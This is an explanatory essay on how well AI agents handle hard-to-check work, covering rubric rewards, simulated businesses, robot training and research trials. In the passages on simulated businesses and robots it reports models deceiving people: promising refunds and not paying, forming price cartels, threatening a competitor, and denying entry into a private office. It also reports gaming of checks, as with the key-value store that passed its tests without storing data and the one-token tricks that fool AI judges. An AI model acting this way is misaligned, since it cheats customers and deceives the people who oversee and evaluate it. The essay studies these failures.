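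Partial credit lets a model learn from a task even when none of its attempts is fully correct. Four attempts with rewards of 0.7, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3 have advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If only fully correct attempts earned a reward, all four would have scored zero and the model would have learned nothing from them.

Gunjal and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Rubrics as Rewards*. One language model used a reference answer to write a checklist for each medical or scientific question, and another marked attempts against the checklist. On a test of medical conversations, models trained this way scored up to about 30% higher than those trained on a single overall grade from an AI judge. Rubrics can therefore extend reinforcement learning to some work without a single correct answer. Medicine suits them well because doctors agree on much of what a good answer should contain. In a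 rubric for a business plan, however, an item such as "chooses a product that local people will want" would be no easier to mark than the whole plan.

Good rubrics are also expensive when experts write them. For the *HealthBench* test, Arora and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI worked with 262 physicians to produce 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations.

AI judges are cheaper, but they can make mistakes that no competent person would. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao et al., 2025) found that several leading models often marked an answer correct when it consisted only of a colon or an opening phrase such as "Thought process:". Training a judge on examples of these empty answers greatly reduced the problem. KataGo's developers took a similar approach when they trained it on rings of stones. This fixes the known trick, but a model in training may find another.

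Judging is hardest in fields where even experts have no agreed method. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, asked experts to score more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety, then compared models' scores with theirs. Todd reports rapid improvement over three years and calculates that models would match the experts in the first half of 2028 if the trend continued. Newsroom America reports that models fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's November update. In such fields, an AI judge is still a poorer source of rewards than an expert.

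### Do skills carry over?

Developers may not need a separate reward for every kind of work if a model that learns to solve mathematics problems also becomes better at planning a project. The evidence is mixed. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan et al., 2025) examined more than 20 models and found that most of those that had become better at mathematics gained little elsewhere. But in a controlled comparison using only mathematics problems, reinforcement learning improved a model's results in other fields, while training it to imitate worked solutions often made them worse. Many of the tests outside mathematics also had answers that a program could check, so the study is weaker evidence about work that needs human judgement.

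The Remote Labor Index is more relevant because people judge its results. Agents' scores on it have risen steeply, which would be hard to explain if agents had improved only at tasks with automatic checks. Some of the gain may come from training on similar projects with rubrics or human graders, so the rise does not prove that skills carried over from mathematics and programming.

In June, METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks to test Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. But on a more open-ended research task, the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. In November, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a "substantial step" above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

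Todd replies that people confuse being worse at something with not improving at it. He estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on harder-to-check tasks, and cites gains in law, finance, creative writing and philosophy. In a New York Times quiz, readers preferred AI-written text to that of famous authors more than half the time. These gains are good evidence that AI is improving outside mathematics and programming. But charting progress requires a way to score it, so the charts tend to leave out the work that is hardest to judge. It is also much easier to ask readers which text they prefer than to judge a year of management.

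A two-year lag can also mean a very large difference in ability. At their recent pace, METR's time horizons double almost seven times in two years, so the lagging skill would have a horizon about 100 times shorter. At the slower pace METR measured earlier, it would be about 11 times shorter. Todd's estimate is therefore compatible with both rapid improvement and the poor results of agents in business. Ordinary work will follow the same path as programming two years later if the lag stays constant, but the wait could be much longer if the lag grows. Researchers have not yet measured uncheckable work over enough years to know which is happening.

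### Why no check is complete

Even in software, where automatic checks work best, Krentsel and colleagues argue that a passed check can't guarantee a good result. They describe a developer or agent that keeps revising a program, *P*, until an evaluator, *E*, accepts it:

*E*(*P*, *R*, *M*) = pass

*R* stands for the written requirements, which only approximate what people want. Krentsel and colleagues call this difference the requirement gap. *M* stands for the assumptions about the environment in which the program will run. These only approximate the real world, and they call that difference the model gap.

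The main example is a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. An agent asked to make one faster produced a version that handled six times as many requests and passed every correctness test, but didn't store the values. The test values followed a predictable pattern, so the program could regenerate them on request. The developers had left a requirement gap by not thinking to specify that a store must keep whatever its users give it. They had also left a model gap by testing it with predictable values, although real users' data can be anything.

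A third gap arises when a program breaks the written requirements and the evaluator misses it. Better testing can close this gap, and a formal proof can rule it out for every case that *M* covers. But even a perfect proof depends on *R* and *M*, and Krentsel and colleagues give several reasons why nobody can certify that these are complete. People often recognise a bad result more easily than they can state the rule it breaks. They also discover what they want by using a system. A company may realise that large refunds need human approval only after an agent has paid out a four-figure refund. The world changes too, so a program that ran correctly for months can fail after a software update on the computer.

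An AI judge doesn't remove the problem. A judge that has learned from past human decisions could match all of them and still disagree with people about a new case. Adding more AI reviewers helps little if they all work from the same incomplete requirements.

Neither gap matters much in Go, so a program that wins in training has done what its developers wanted. Success in training doesn't guarantee this in the open world, but a system that hasn't been fully checked can still be useful. People have relied on imperfectly tested software for decades, and the agents' compiler worked well enough to compile Linux. Incomplete checks can support a great deal of progress as long as someone notices and corrects the failures they miss.

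Krentsel and colleagues therefore propose a second, slower loop around the first. People watch how the software behaves in use, limit the damage when it goes wrong, and revise the requirements, assumptions or tests before the agent tries again. They expect human judgement and realistic testing to become the main bottlenecks as code gets easier to write. The owner of an AI-run shop can use the same loop, but each round has to wait for customers to react.

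## Practice: what can and cannot be simulated

Waiting for customers is a serious handicap because learning by trial and error takes so many trials. AlphaZero played 21 million training games of Go. If an agent learned shopkeeping the same way, with a month of trading in place of each game, it would need 1.75 million shop-years, or 1,000 shops trading for 1,750 years. If every shop lost $8,000 a month, as Andon Labs' San Francisco shop did, the losses would total $168 billion. Ataraxos, the Stratego program that cost only a few thousand dollars to train, played 163 million games. The same number of months in a shop would take 13.6 million shop-years and lose $1.3 trillion.

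Practice can also be measured in decisions instead of results. A game of Go lasts about 200 moves, so AlphaZero made roughly 4.2 billion decisions in practice. A model running Andon Labs' simulated vending machine exchanges 3,000 to 6,000 messages in a simulated year. If a shop requires 5,000 decisions a year, 4.2 billion decisions would still take 840,000 shop-years.

Language models need less practice than AlphaZero did, because their training text already includes a lot about prices, suppliers and customers. But a reinforcement learning run of a million attempts, each lasting a month, would still take about 83,000 years of running a shop and lose $8 billion. A developer could cut each attempt to a single day, but one day's revenue is a much worse guide to whether the agent chose well.

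*Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019), by Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, lists nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning outside simulators. Three have since eased. Learning from old records alone was a specialised problem then, but every language model now starts that way. Very large sets of possible actions are less of a barrier to a model that can write any email or program. Operators wanted systems to explain their decisions, and language models readily give reasons, though these may not be the real causes.

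The other six obstacles remain: few real trials, rules the system must not break while it learns, vague or conflicting goals, partly hidden and changeable surroundings, long delays before results, and the need to react in real time. A good simulator would remove the first two, since it can run a million trials and mistakes made in it harm nobody.

### Simulated businesses

Vending-Bench 2 gives a model $500, a vending machine in San Francisco and a simulated year in which to make as much money as possible. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and moves stock from a storeroom to the machine. Andon Labs added difficulties it had encountered while running real machines. Some suppliers overcharge or switch the goods, deliveries arrive late, and a reliable supplier may go out of business.

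GPT-6 Astra finished with an average balance of about $15,500 over five runs, a profit of about $41 a day. Claude Opus 5 came second with about $11,200. The best models worked steadily all year and found cheap suppliers. In an interview with Latent Space, Andon Labs' founders guessed that a decent human would earn far more than the models did. Claude Opus 4.7 was the leader then, and Astra has since beaten its result by about 40%.

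*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) simulates a more complicated company. A model starts with $1 million and no customers, and runs a software subscription business for 500 simulated days. It can use 34 tools, from pricing and advertising to research projects, and search 19 tables of company records. The simulator contains 26 groups of customers, each with its own tastes and budget, which the model has to work out from sales, cancellations and complaints. Customers' expectations rise as a competitor improves its product.

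Each of the 16 models had three attempts, and Chen and colleagues ranked them by their best one.

| Player | Final cash, best run | Runs ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | $15.8 million | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.4 million | 0 of 3 |

No other model kept as much as $100,000. The top program uses no language model. It keeps its prices fixed, focuses on a few customer groups and adjusts its computing capacity to recent use.

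The program's win is weaker evidence against the models than it looks. Chen and colleagues tried many versions of the program in the simulator and reported the best, whereas each model started its company without having seen the simulator before. Those trials amounted to practice, so the program's score mainly shows how much practice helps, and only secondarily that the models lack business sense.

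However, ranking the models by their best runs overstates their ability. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt around day 190 in both of its other attempts, and a real company's owner gets only one attempt. Even the best runs missed most of the possible profit, for which Chen and colleagues give a loose upper limit of $2.2 billion. In a 50-day version of the simulation, no model finished above its starting balance, although a company that spent almost nothing would presumably have kept most of its money.

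The scaffold also made a large difference. Fable 5 and Sol did worse with their makers' own coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, than with a very simple scaffold. With those tools, the models took far fewer steps per simulated day, perhaps because the tools come with instructions written for software engineering. Chen and colleagues have not reported results for the newest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

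### What a simulated market leaves out

A simulator's designer has to decide how other people will react. In Vending-Bench, a language model plays the suppliers, and Chen and colleagues object that an agent may gain from making promises nobody would believe. In their own simulator, customers follow a formula and subscribe if the product's quality exceeds the minimum they will accept at that price. An agent can't talk these customers into subscribing, but they have only the preferences that the designers thought of.

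Real customers were stranger than simulated ones. When Andon Labs put its first vending machine in Anthropic's office, the founders expected the AI agent running it to study which snacks sold best. But customers wrote to it on Slack to order odd speciality items, according to Latent Space. When the agent held a vote on a name for its new AI chief executive, one person convinced it that Apple's head, Tim Cook, had agreed to cast the votes of all the company's employees. The agent counted 164,000 votes for that person's suggestion.

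In the conference talk *Vending-Bench*, Lukas Petersson (2026) gives more examples from the Stockholm café. Gemini, the first model to run the café, agreed to a customer's request for a 99% discount. Andon Labs replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was much harder to fool. But GPT-5.5 turned away an influencer who offered to promote the café to 17,000 followers in return for something free, an offer Petersson thought might have been worth accepting. Designers can add people like these to a simulator, but usually only after encountering them in the real world.

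The simulators also make it too easy to find customers, which is what agents in real businesses have struggled with most. In Vending-Bench 2, sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week, so people come whether or not the agent does anything to attract them. In CEO-Bench, spending on advertising brings in customers at a hidden rate, and the agent doesn't have to write a convincing advertisement.

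Even perfect records of a real business don't show what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. When Andon Labs asked GPT-5.5 to justify the café's opening hours, the model examined past sales and concluded that the hours were ideal because the café had sold nothing outside them, although it had never been open at those times. A program playing Go can return to the same position and try the other move, but the café would have to open early for several weeks, pay the staff, and then decide whether any extra sales came from the new hours or from better weather.

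### When a model suspects a simulation

Vending-Bench is also flawed as a place to practise because a model can profit from bad behaviour. In one run that the founders described to Latent Space, a simulated customer asked Claude Opus 4.6 to refund a faulty product. In its written reasoning, the model weighed honesty against the fact that every dollar counted, then promised the refund and never paid it. In a version where several agents compete at the same site, Claude models formed price cartels, and Claude Mythos Preview made a competitor dependent on it for supplies, then threatened to stop supplying it. Recent models from OpenAI and Google rarely did such things, though the founders could not rule out that OpenAI's models were better at hiding such behaviour.

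Some of this behaviour may depend on whether the model thinks the people it deals with are real. Petersson describes a run in which Claude Fable considered withholding a refund because a simulated customer could not be harmed. Models behaved worse when Andon Labs told them outright that they were in a simulation and that their actions affected nobody.

People also do things in video games that they would never do in life. This causes little concern because people can tell the two apart. The founders say that models are very good at recognising simulations, but models may not always recognise reality. A model that mistook real customers for simulated ones could cheat them on the assumption that this harmed no one.

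This limits the use of simulated businesses for training as well as for measurement. Opus 4.6 saved money by not paying a refund and faced no consequences, since the customer could not sue or warn others. Reinforcement learning in such a simulator would make a model more likely to withhold refunds. Developers could add lawsuits and bad reviews, but they would then have to guess how often each occurs, and a model might learn to cheat just below the level at which the simulator penalizes it.

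### Teaching a robot in simulation

Robots have the same shortage of practice in physical form. After each failed attempt somebody has to put the objects back, and a bad failure can break the robot. World Labs' *Real-to-sim-to-real* (2026) describes one way to practise in simulation instead:

1. Engineers record the real task, including the robot, its cameras, the objects and some demonstrations.
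2. They build a simulation of it, then play the same sequence of movements in both and compare where the objects end up.
3. They generate thousands of variations with different lighting, clutter, object positions, weights and friction.
4. The robot's policy trains on these variations.
5. The engineers run the policy on the real robot.

The third step, which roboticists call domain randomisation, deals with errors that the engineers can't remove. For example, a robot might lift a half-kilogram box, which weighs 4.9 newtons, by pressing on two opposite sides. Friction on each side can support at most μ times the pressing force, where μ depends on the two surfaces. If μ is 0.5 in the simulation, pressing with 4.9 newtons is just enough, because 2 × 0.5 × 4.9 = 4.9. But if the real μ is 0.4, friction supports only 3.9 newtons and the box falls. Training with values of μ from 0.3 to 0.7 would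 teach the robot to press with at least 8.2 newtons. That force works across the whole range, although it might crush a soft box.

The example also shows why contact is so hard to simulate. A small error in the simulated friction can change whether the box holds or slips. Cables and packaging are even harder to simulate because they bend, so a simple model of their shape soon becomes wrong.

In another approach, people demonstrate a task by steering a real robot through it, and a model learns to reproduce the movements. A vision-language-action model learns this way but also draws on general knowledge from text and pictures. It turns camera images and a written instruction into movement commands. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) reports that such models can work in unfamiliar settings and carry skills from one kind of robot to another. Demonstrations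 include real friction, so nobody has to model it, but each one takes time on a physical robot.

Robot-specific training may matter less than many engineers assumed. Bhamidipaty and colleagues also cite two 2026 papers in which OpenAI's Astra, a general-purpose model, beat the best vision-language-action models at handling objects.

World Labs trained its policies entirely in simulation, and the policies then ran on real robots for an hour at a time without human help, in tasks such as routing a power cord around a refrigerator, moving test tubes and picking single pencils out of a pile. That is impressive for work with bendable cables and tight fits. But an hour without a failure does not rule out an average of one failure every 20 minutes, since a robot that unreliable would still get through a given hour about 5% of the time. A factory would want to see weeks of operation. The results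 also come from World Labs itself, which hopes to supply the technology to robotics companies.

### Robots in homes and factories

Robots are getting better at household work faster than some roboticists expected. The roboticist Benjie Holson set 15 everyday challenges for robots, from opening a door with a round knob to hanging up a dress shirt, and expected them to last for years. Scientific American reports that within months, a robot from the company Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of them, including washing windows and spreading peanut butter. Completing a challenge doesn't show how often the robot fails at it, which a household would also need to know.

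Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that today's robots can perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in US jobs, though mostly in limited settings, such as a warehouse where engineers have fixed everything in place. Robots can do much of the work of drivers and warehouse staff, but little of what nurses and general repairers do, even under highly controlled conditions.

Robots are cheaper than people for only 0.3% of job tasks, and if prices fall as they have in the past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. Anthropic also estimates that, in a typical year, robots master roughly 2% of the physical tasks that were still beyond them. At that pace, they would still be unable to do half of today's remaining tasks in 34 years. Both projections depend on past rates continuing, which the quick progress on Holson's list gives reason to doubt.

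*Butter-Bench* (2025), from Andon Labs, tests whether language models can direct robots without special training. A model controls a small wheeled robot in an office and carries out household errands by choosing actions such as driving, turning, taking a photograph or sending a message. The best models scored 40% in October 2025, compared with 95% for people. Developers have replaced those models several times since, so the 40% is out of date.

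The company's newer test, Drone-Bench, asks a model to write the software for a drone that finds and follows a particular person in an office. The model does not control the drone's movements in flight, because it would be too slow to keep up with anyone. Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* divides the job into five parts: mapping the office from video, working out the drone's position, flying between rooms, recognising the person and following them. Andon Labs rebuilt each part in software so that models could attempt it repeatedly.

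Drone-Bench uses the work of Andon's staff with AI coding tools as its standard, so it has no score for people working without AI. Of the 15 models tested, Claude Fable 5 did best. Its best results in ten simulations matched or beat the standard in four parts but reached only about 47% of it in mapping. On average, it met the standard in three parts. The models' average results trailed their best ones by about six months.

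Andon then put Fable 5's software on a real drone. The drone followed a person more closely than the standard program did, but it could not get from room to room by itself. Errors in the map made its estimate of its own position wrong, and it flew into a wall that it had mistaken for a doorway. The mission failed because of one weak part, even though the other parts worked. The test used slow drones in a single office, so results outdoors or in a crowd might be quite different.

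Models are much further ahead at programming a robot that already works. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7, working alone, programmed a robot dog about 20 times as fast as the fastest human team. In August 2025, Opus 4.1's role was only to assist one of the teams. Writing such a program is a software task with quick feedback, the kind of task agents do best.

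Models that behave well in text do not reliably behave well when they control a robot. Bhamidipaty and colleagues put five Claude models through six everyday situations, first as written descriptions and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written versions but often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers chose the situations to provoke failures, so these rates should not be expected in a home. But a model controlling a robot has to find the knife and the toddler in camera images, whereas a written description already identifies what matters in the scene.

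### Better places to practise

Developers hope to overcome the limits of any one simulator by training models in many of them, such as imitation web shops, office programs and company databases. This variety might discourage agents from learning habits that work in only one environment, as randomising friction in simulation does for robots.

The evidence on whether business skills learned this way carry over is thin. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable both scored lower on Vending-Bench than the older Opus 4.7. Petersson attributes the drop in Opus 4.8 to the removal of a part of training meant to develop business skills, a change Anthropic described in its report on the model. If that is right, the training had helped with running a simulated business, and better coding did not make up for its loss.

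The order of the models changes from one simulated business to another. In CEO-Bench, Fable 5 finished with $12.6 million in its best run and Opus 4.7 with about $71,000. In MMM-Bench, a later Fable was the only model to sell steadily. With so few runs, chance explains some of the variation. Still, a company choosing an agent to run its shop should not rely on a single simulated business to compare agents.

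Robotics has better evidence. World Labs builds its simulations partly with learned world models, which are simulators that a neural network has learned from data, as MuZero did with games. To check the simulations, it ran each version of a policy through 2,000 simulated trials and 100 real ones, in a task where a robot passes a cube from one arm to the other. Versions that did better in simulation also did better on the robot, and they failed with the cube in similar places in both. A developer could therefore discard weak versions without trying them on hardware. Self-driving car companies also train their systems on both real and simulated driving.

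Markets have no equivalent simulator yet. The closest is a language model prompted to answer as a customer, but it is trained mainly on what people write, and people do not always buy what they say they like. A world model of customers would need records of real purchases, including what people did when prices and products changed.

Some agents already build rough simulators for themselves. In one Drone-Bench attempt, Fable 5 built a flat, overhead simulation of the office as it imagined it and tested its program there to catch simple bugs before submitting. In CEO-Bench, it wrote code to project the company's cash under different rates of customer loss. Both simulators were crude, but an agent can improve them as it learns more about its surroundings.

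Andon Labs has also tried a third approach, copying a business that already exists. It saves a live agent's history, including all its messages and records, clones the environment, and simulates what happens next. The agent begins with a real past, and Petersson reports that it is much less likely to suspect a simulation, especially in the first few turns. When he asked the copied manager of the San Francisco shop whether it was in a simulation, it replied that it ran a real store on Union Street.

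Researchers can repeat a single event by copying the system in which it happened. At one of Andon Labs' radio stations, Gemini had agreed to a listener's request for a song closely associated with Nazi marches. The company copied the station and repeated the request 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song in more than 90% of trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. With only 25 trials each, the last two could still play it up to about 11% of the time. In some of its reasoning, Gemini noted the song's history and the need for care, but it played the song anyway.

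These copies are most trustworthy for the first decision after the split. After that, the copy relies on imperfect simulated customers and drifts further from the real business with each exchange. Andon Labs could measure the drift by running a copy beside the live shop for a month and comparing their sales. Until it does, a copied shop is better suited to testing how an agent answers a difficult request than to teaching it which products will sell.

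Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, argue for training agents in real commerce instead. They propose supply networks in which payments, deliveries and specifications provide an independent check on each result. They also want agents to work in more predictable environments. Search engines, for example, shuffle their top results for variety. People tolerate this, but it can derail an agent partway through a long task. In their example, an agent buys goods in six steps, from finding suppliers to checking the delivery. If the environment responds correctly 90% of the time at each step, the purchase succeeds only 53% of the time.

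That figure assumes that the agent never tries again. If it could repeat each failed step once, with the same chance of success, 94% of purchases would go through. An agent can search again for a supplier, but it can't always take back a payment, so retrying would raise the figure, but not that far. Ding and Wang's larger claim, that agents will learn better from real commerce than from simulation, is still a prediction. They work for Alibaba, which runs some of the world's largest online marketplaces and could test the claim by training one agent on real orders and another on simulated ones.

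## Deciding what to do when nobody has defined the problem

An agent buying goods from a supplier usually knows what it has to buy. A café manager often has to work that out first. Suppose lunch sales drop by a fifth. Before anyone can solve the problem, the manager has to decide what the problem is and do something about it:

1. Choose a goal. The café could try to win its lunch customers back, or close at lunch and save the wages.
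2. Gather what matters, such as the prices at a new sandwich shop across the road.
3. Turn the goal and the facts into a solvable problem, for instance whether a $9 lunch deal would earn more than it costs.
4. Start, without waiting for the owner to ask.
5. Notice if the plan is wrong, and go back to an earlier step.

In Go, the rules settle the first three steps, and a program acts because it is its turn. It still has to notice when a plan is failing, but it searches again at every move, so it loses little by dropping a plan.

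### Setting up the problem

In *Anchor*, Rana and Ivanov (2026) introduce ERP-Bench, a benchmark that tests how well agents gather facts and turn a request into a solvable problem. It is named after enterprise resource planning, the software in which a firm keeps its orders, stock, purchases and invoices. In each of its 300 tasks, an agent has to meet customers' orders at a simulated firm by deciding what to take from the warehouse, what to buy and from whom, and what to make in the factory.

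Every task has an underlying optimisation problem, with a quantity to minimise, usually spending, and constraints that any answer must satisfy. For example, if a customer orders 20 chairs and the warehouse has five, the firm needs 15 more.

| Supplier | Price per chair | Minimum order | Note in the supplier's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40 | 20 | None |
| B | $46 | 1 | None |
| C | $35 | 1 | Do not order until further notice |

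If *a*, *b* and *c* are the numbers of chairs bought from suppliers A, B and C, the problem is to minimise 40*a* + 46*b* + 35*c*, provided that *a* + *b* + *c* is at least 15, *a* is either zero or at least 20, and *c* is zero. The best answer is to buy 15 chairs from B for $690. An agent that looked for the lowest permitted unit price would buy 20 from A for $800, which is $110 more than necessary. An agent that didn't read the note would break a rule by buying 15 from C for $525.

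The agent never sees the equations. It gets a written request containing some of the rules and has to find the rest in the software, including in notes on suppliers and customers. Rana and Ivanov wrote the equations first, with help from ten specialists in this kind of software, then used the equations to generate the request, the firm's records and the scoring program, so they know the best possible result for every task.

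In 15,000 trials, agents satisfied all the hard constraints 25.9% of the time and found the best answer 17.4% of the time. When they satisfied the constraints, they found the best answer in about two-thirds of trials, and their plans scored an average of 93.4 out of 100 for quality. The agents had much more trouble meeting the constraints than choosing a good plan from those that met them. The figures don't show whether the agents overlooked the constraints, forgot them or made mistakes when entering the orders.

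The averages understate what the best agents could do because they include weaker models and agents that had to work through a web browser or by clicking on screenshots. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 61% of the tasks at least once in five attempts when it could write code, compared with 38% when it worked from screenshots. Stronger models have since replaced it. A firm would still need to know which of the five attempts to trust. The tasks are also easier than much office work in one respect, because the requests state the goal and the rules more explicitly than many real ones do, as Rana and Ivanov acknowledge. For example, somebody has already decided that the firm should spend as little as possible.

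### Judging what is worth doing

One of METR's November 2026 tasks, designing evaluations of AI, is closer to choosing a goal. METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, but Newsroom America also reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this task, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

These statements seem to conflict, but both could be true if a design can meet METR's minimum standard without being something its staff would use. In that case, the models have improved considerably in a year but still don't save METR any work. Newsroom America doesn't explain what that standard was, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

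Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR probably used the same collection of arguments in September, when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release (METR, 2026). Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

Choosing between possible projects is a more practical kind of judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested it with pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The paper kept 92 pairs on which the researchers had a clear preference, and estimates that another researcher would agree with that preference 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

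With so few pairs, chance could move Fable's score by about ten percentage points either way. Fable may have done little better than guessing, and it probably did worse than the researchers. The test also shows that human judgement in this field is noisy, since people would disagree almost a quarter of the time even on pairs chosen for agreement.

Models sometimes make sensible choices. Ethan Mollick was impressed by the newsletter business that Fable 5.2 picked from 22 ideas, though nobody has launched it. In Bottleneck Labs' trial, Grok 4.5 sensibly chose to sell CV rewrites because "people pay for that pain point immediately", but its plan for selling them was weaker. It skipped marketing and went straight to mass emails.

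### An attempt at open-ended research

A research project involves every step from choosing a goal to noticing that the plan is wrong. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could carry one out. The study was part of the CRUX project, which had earlier published an iPhone app. The researchers gave the central question from each of two unpublished papers to an agent, which could not look up the answer. People who had written the original papers, and had spent months on the same questions, reviewed the results.

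One question was how to describe and control the personas a language model can adopt, and the other was how to detect when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model is suited to. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and graphics processors for experiments. Its goal was to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference.

The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the choice of data and experiments hard to justify, the conclusions unsupported and the writing very difficult to follow. One agent had tried a few ways of detecting changed data from a model's internal workings and, when those failed, concluded that it couldn't be done.

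The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashed machines, and a person had to fix only one technical fault. Before the trial, nine of 11 collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled the researchers' early ideas.

The two agents went wrong when they tested those ideas. The agent working on personas had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods. After five hours it had some positive results from the first, and it ignored the other two. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours, based on small tests that couldn't settle the question.

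A small test can easily hide a real effect. Suppose a new method raises a success rate from 50% to 60%. In a test on 20 examples, it will show no improvement about a quarter of the time, but on 400 examples this will almost never happen. The agents started with their most original hypothesis and moved on after each failure, so rejecting ideas too early left them with the weakest ones.

They also received plenty of warnings from the AI reviewers they sent their drafts to. One reviewer, a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds and raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The AI reviews listed serious faults alongside trivial ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. Unsuitable data are a reason to start again, but the agents treated this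 problem much like a badly worded sentence.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers might be good enough to train better AI researchers. But both papers the AI reviewers assessed were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. Testing the AI reviewers on a mix of good and bad papers would show whether they can tell the difference.

The trial covered only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approaches. The agents had much less time than the researchers, but that was probably not the main obstacle, since each agent spent less than half of its budget for running the model.

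Other models have failed in similar ways. Kirgis and colleagues saw nearly all the same problems when they repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own scaffold. *ResearchGym* (2026) had already reported impatience, poor use of time and overconfidence in weak hypotheses in an agent running on GPT-5. That agent beat the solutions it was given in only one of 15 attempts, but in that attempt it also surpassed the result of a paper that a major conference had highlighted, so these agents can occasionally do excellent research.

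### How a model can outperform experts and still fail at research

In October 2026, a few months after the CRUX trial, a model outperformed human experts on a different test of research skill. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well a model chooses experiments and learns from them. The model describes an experiment without writing any code, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, runs it and reports what happened. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to do the same job with the same coding agent, at least two for each of eight tasks, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

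Each attempt could use one graphics processor for up to 40 hours. To compare two attempts, Jaffe and Sherburn take the final score of the weaker one and measure how soon the stronger one reached it. If an expert needed all 40 hours and a model reached the same score in 20, the model's compute multiplier on that task is 40 / 20, or 2. Claude Opus 5.5's multiplier averaged 2.3 across the tasks, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model's lead over the best experts could be small.

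The results of TasteVal and CRUX are compatible because the two tests asked for different things.

| | TasteVal | CRUX research trial |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A fixed problem, with data | A research question |
| Measure of success | A numerical score | Whether experts would accept the paper |
| Feedback during the work | Scores on validation data, which are separate from the data used for the final score | Experimental results and AI reviews |
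| End of the run | When the computing or time budget runs out | When the agent considers the paper finished, or at the deadline |
| Human standard | Experts with the same budget | A paper that took months |
| Models | Claude Opus 5.5 and 19 others | Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol |

TasteVal's score replaces many of the judgments that the CRUX agents made badly. A researcher who gives up on a good idea too early can see that the score has stopped rising and return to the idea. No one has to decide what would count as an answer. Each run also continues until the budget is gone, so a model can't stop too soon, as both CRUX agents did. Jaffe and Sherburn say they deliberately chose tasks with quick feedback and easily verified results.

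Opus 5.5 is also newer than the CRUX models, which could explain part of the difference. *Into the Unknown* (2026) gives some evidence on this. It tested Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and seven other agents on 15 open research problems, and almost every submission scored zero by its strictest standard. Of the 135 submissions, 128 lacked adequate versions of the files it required, such as a plan written before the experiments or logs of the training runs. That standard is harsh, because research can be good even when these files are missing or inadequate.

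GPT-6 Astra passed all the research integrity checks on 11 of the 15 problems, but Opus 5.5 did so on only four. So a model can choose experiments better than experts when it is trying to raise a score, and still often fail to produce a study others can rely on.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) cites the CRUX trial in describing a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. There is good evidence that the gap is large, but it is harder to tell whether it is growing. That would require results from at least two dates on both kinds of task, and CRUX has published only one round of its research trial. METR's rating for evaluation design rose over the past year, so models are improving at some open-ended tasks too. The gap could still be growing if they are improving faster at verifiable ones.

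The apparent size of the gap also depends on the measure. In TasteVal, the leading models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, and at that rate it grows 16-fold in a year. The same models' final scores on the same tasks, compared with the experts', have doubled only every 14.6 months, or about 1.8-fold in a year. Comparing the first figure with slow progress on open-ended work would suggest a rapidly growing gap, while the second would suggest a much smaller change. CRUX plans to repeat its trials regularly, and giving newer models similar questions would be a more direct test.

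### Why agents sit idle

An agent that runs a business also has to act when nobody has asked it to. Bottleneck Labs told its agents to "Make as much money as you can, starting now", yet nearly all of them slept for most of the 72-hour trial. In Andon Labs' contest between 15 businesses, GPT-6.2 Astra often asked for human help and judged doing nothing to be the most profitable strategy. The agents may have been unable to find something useful to do, their training may have made them cautious, or the scoring may have made doing nothing sensible.

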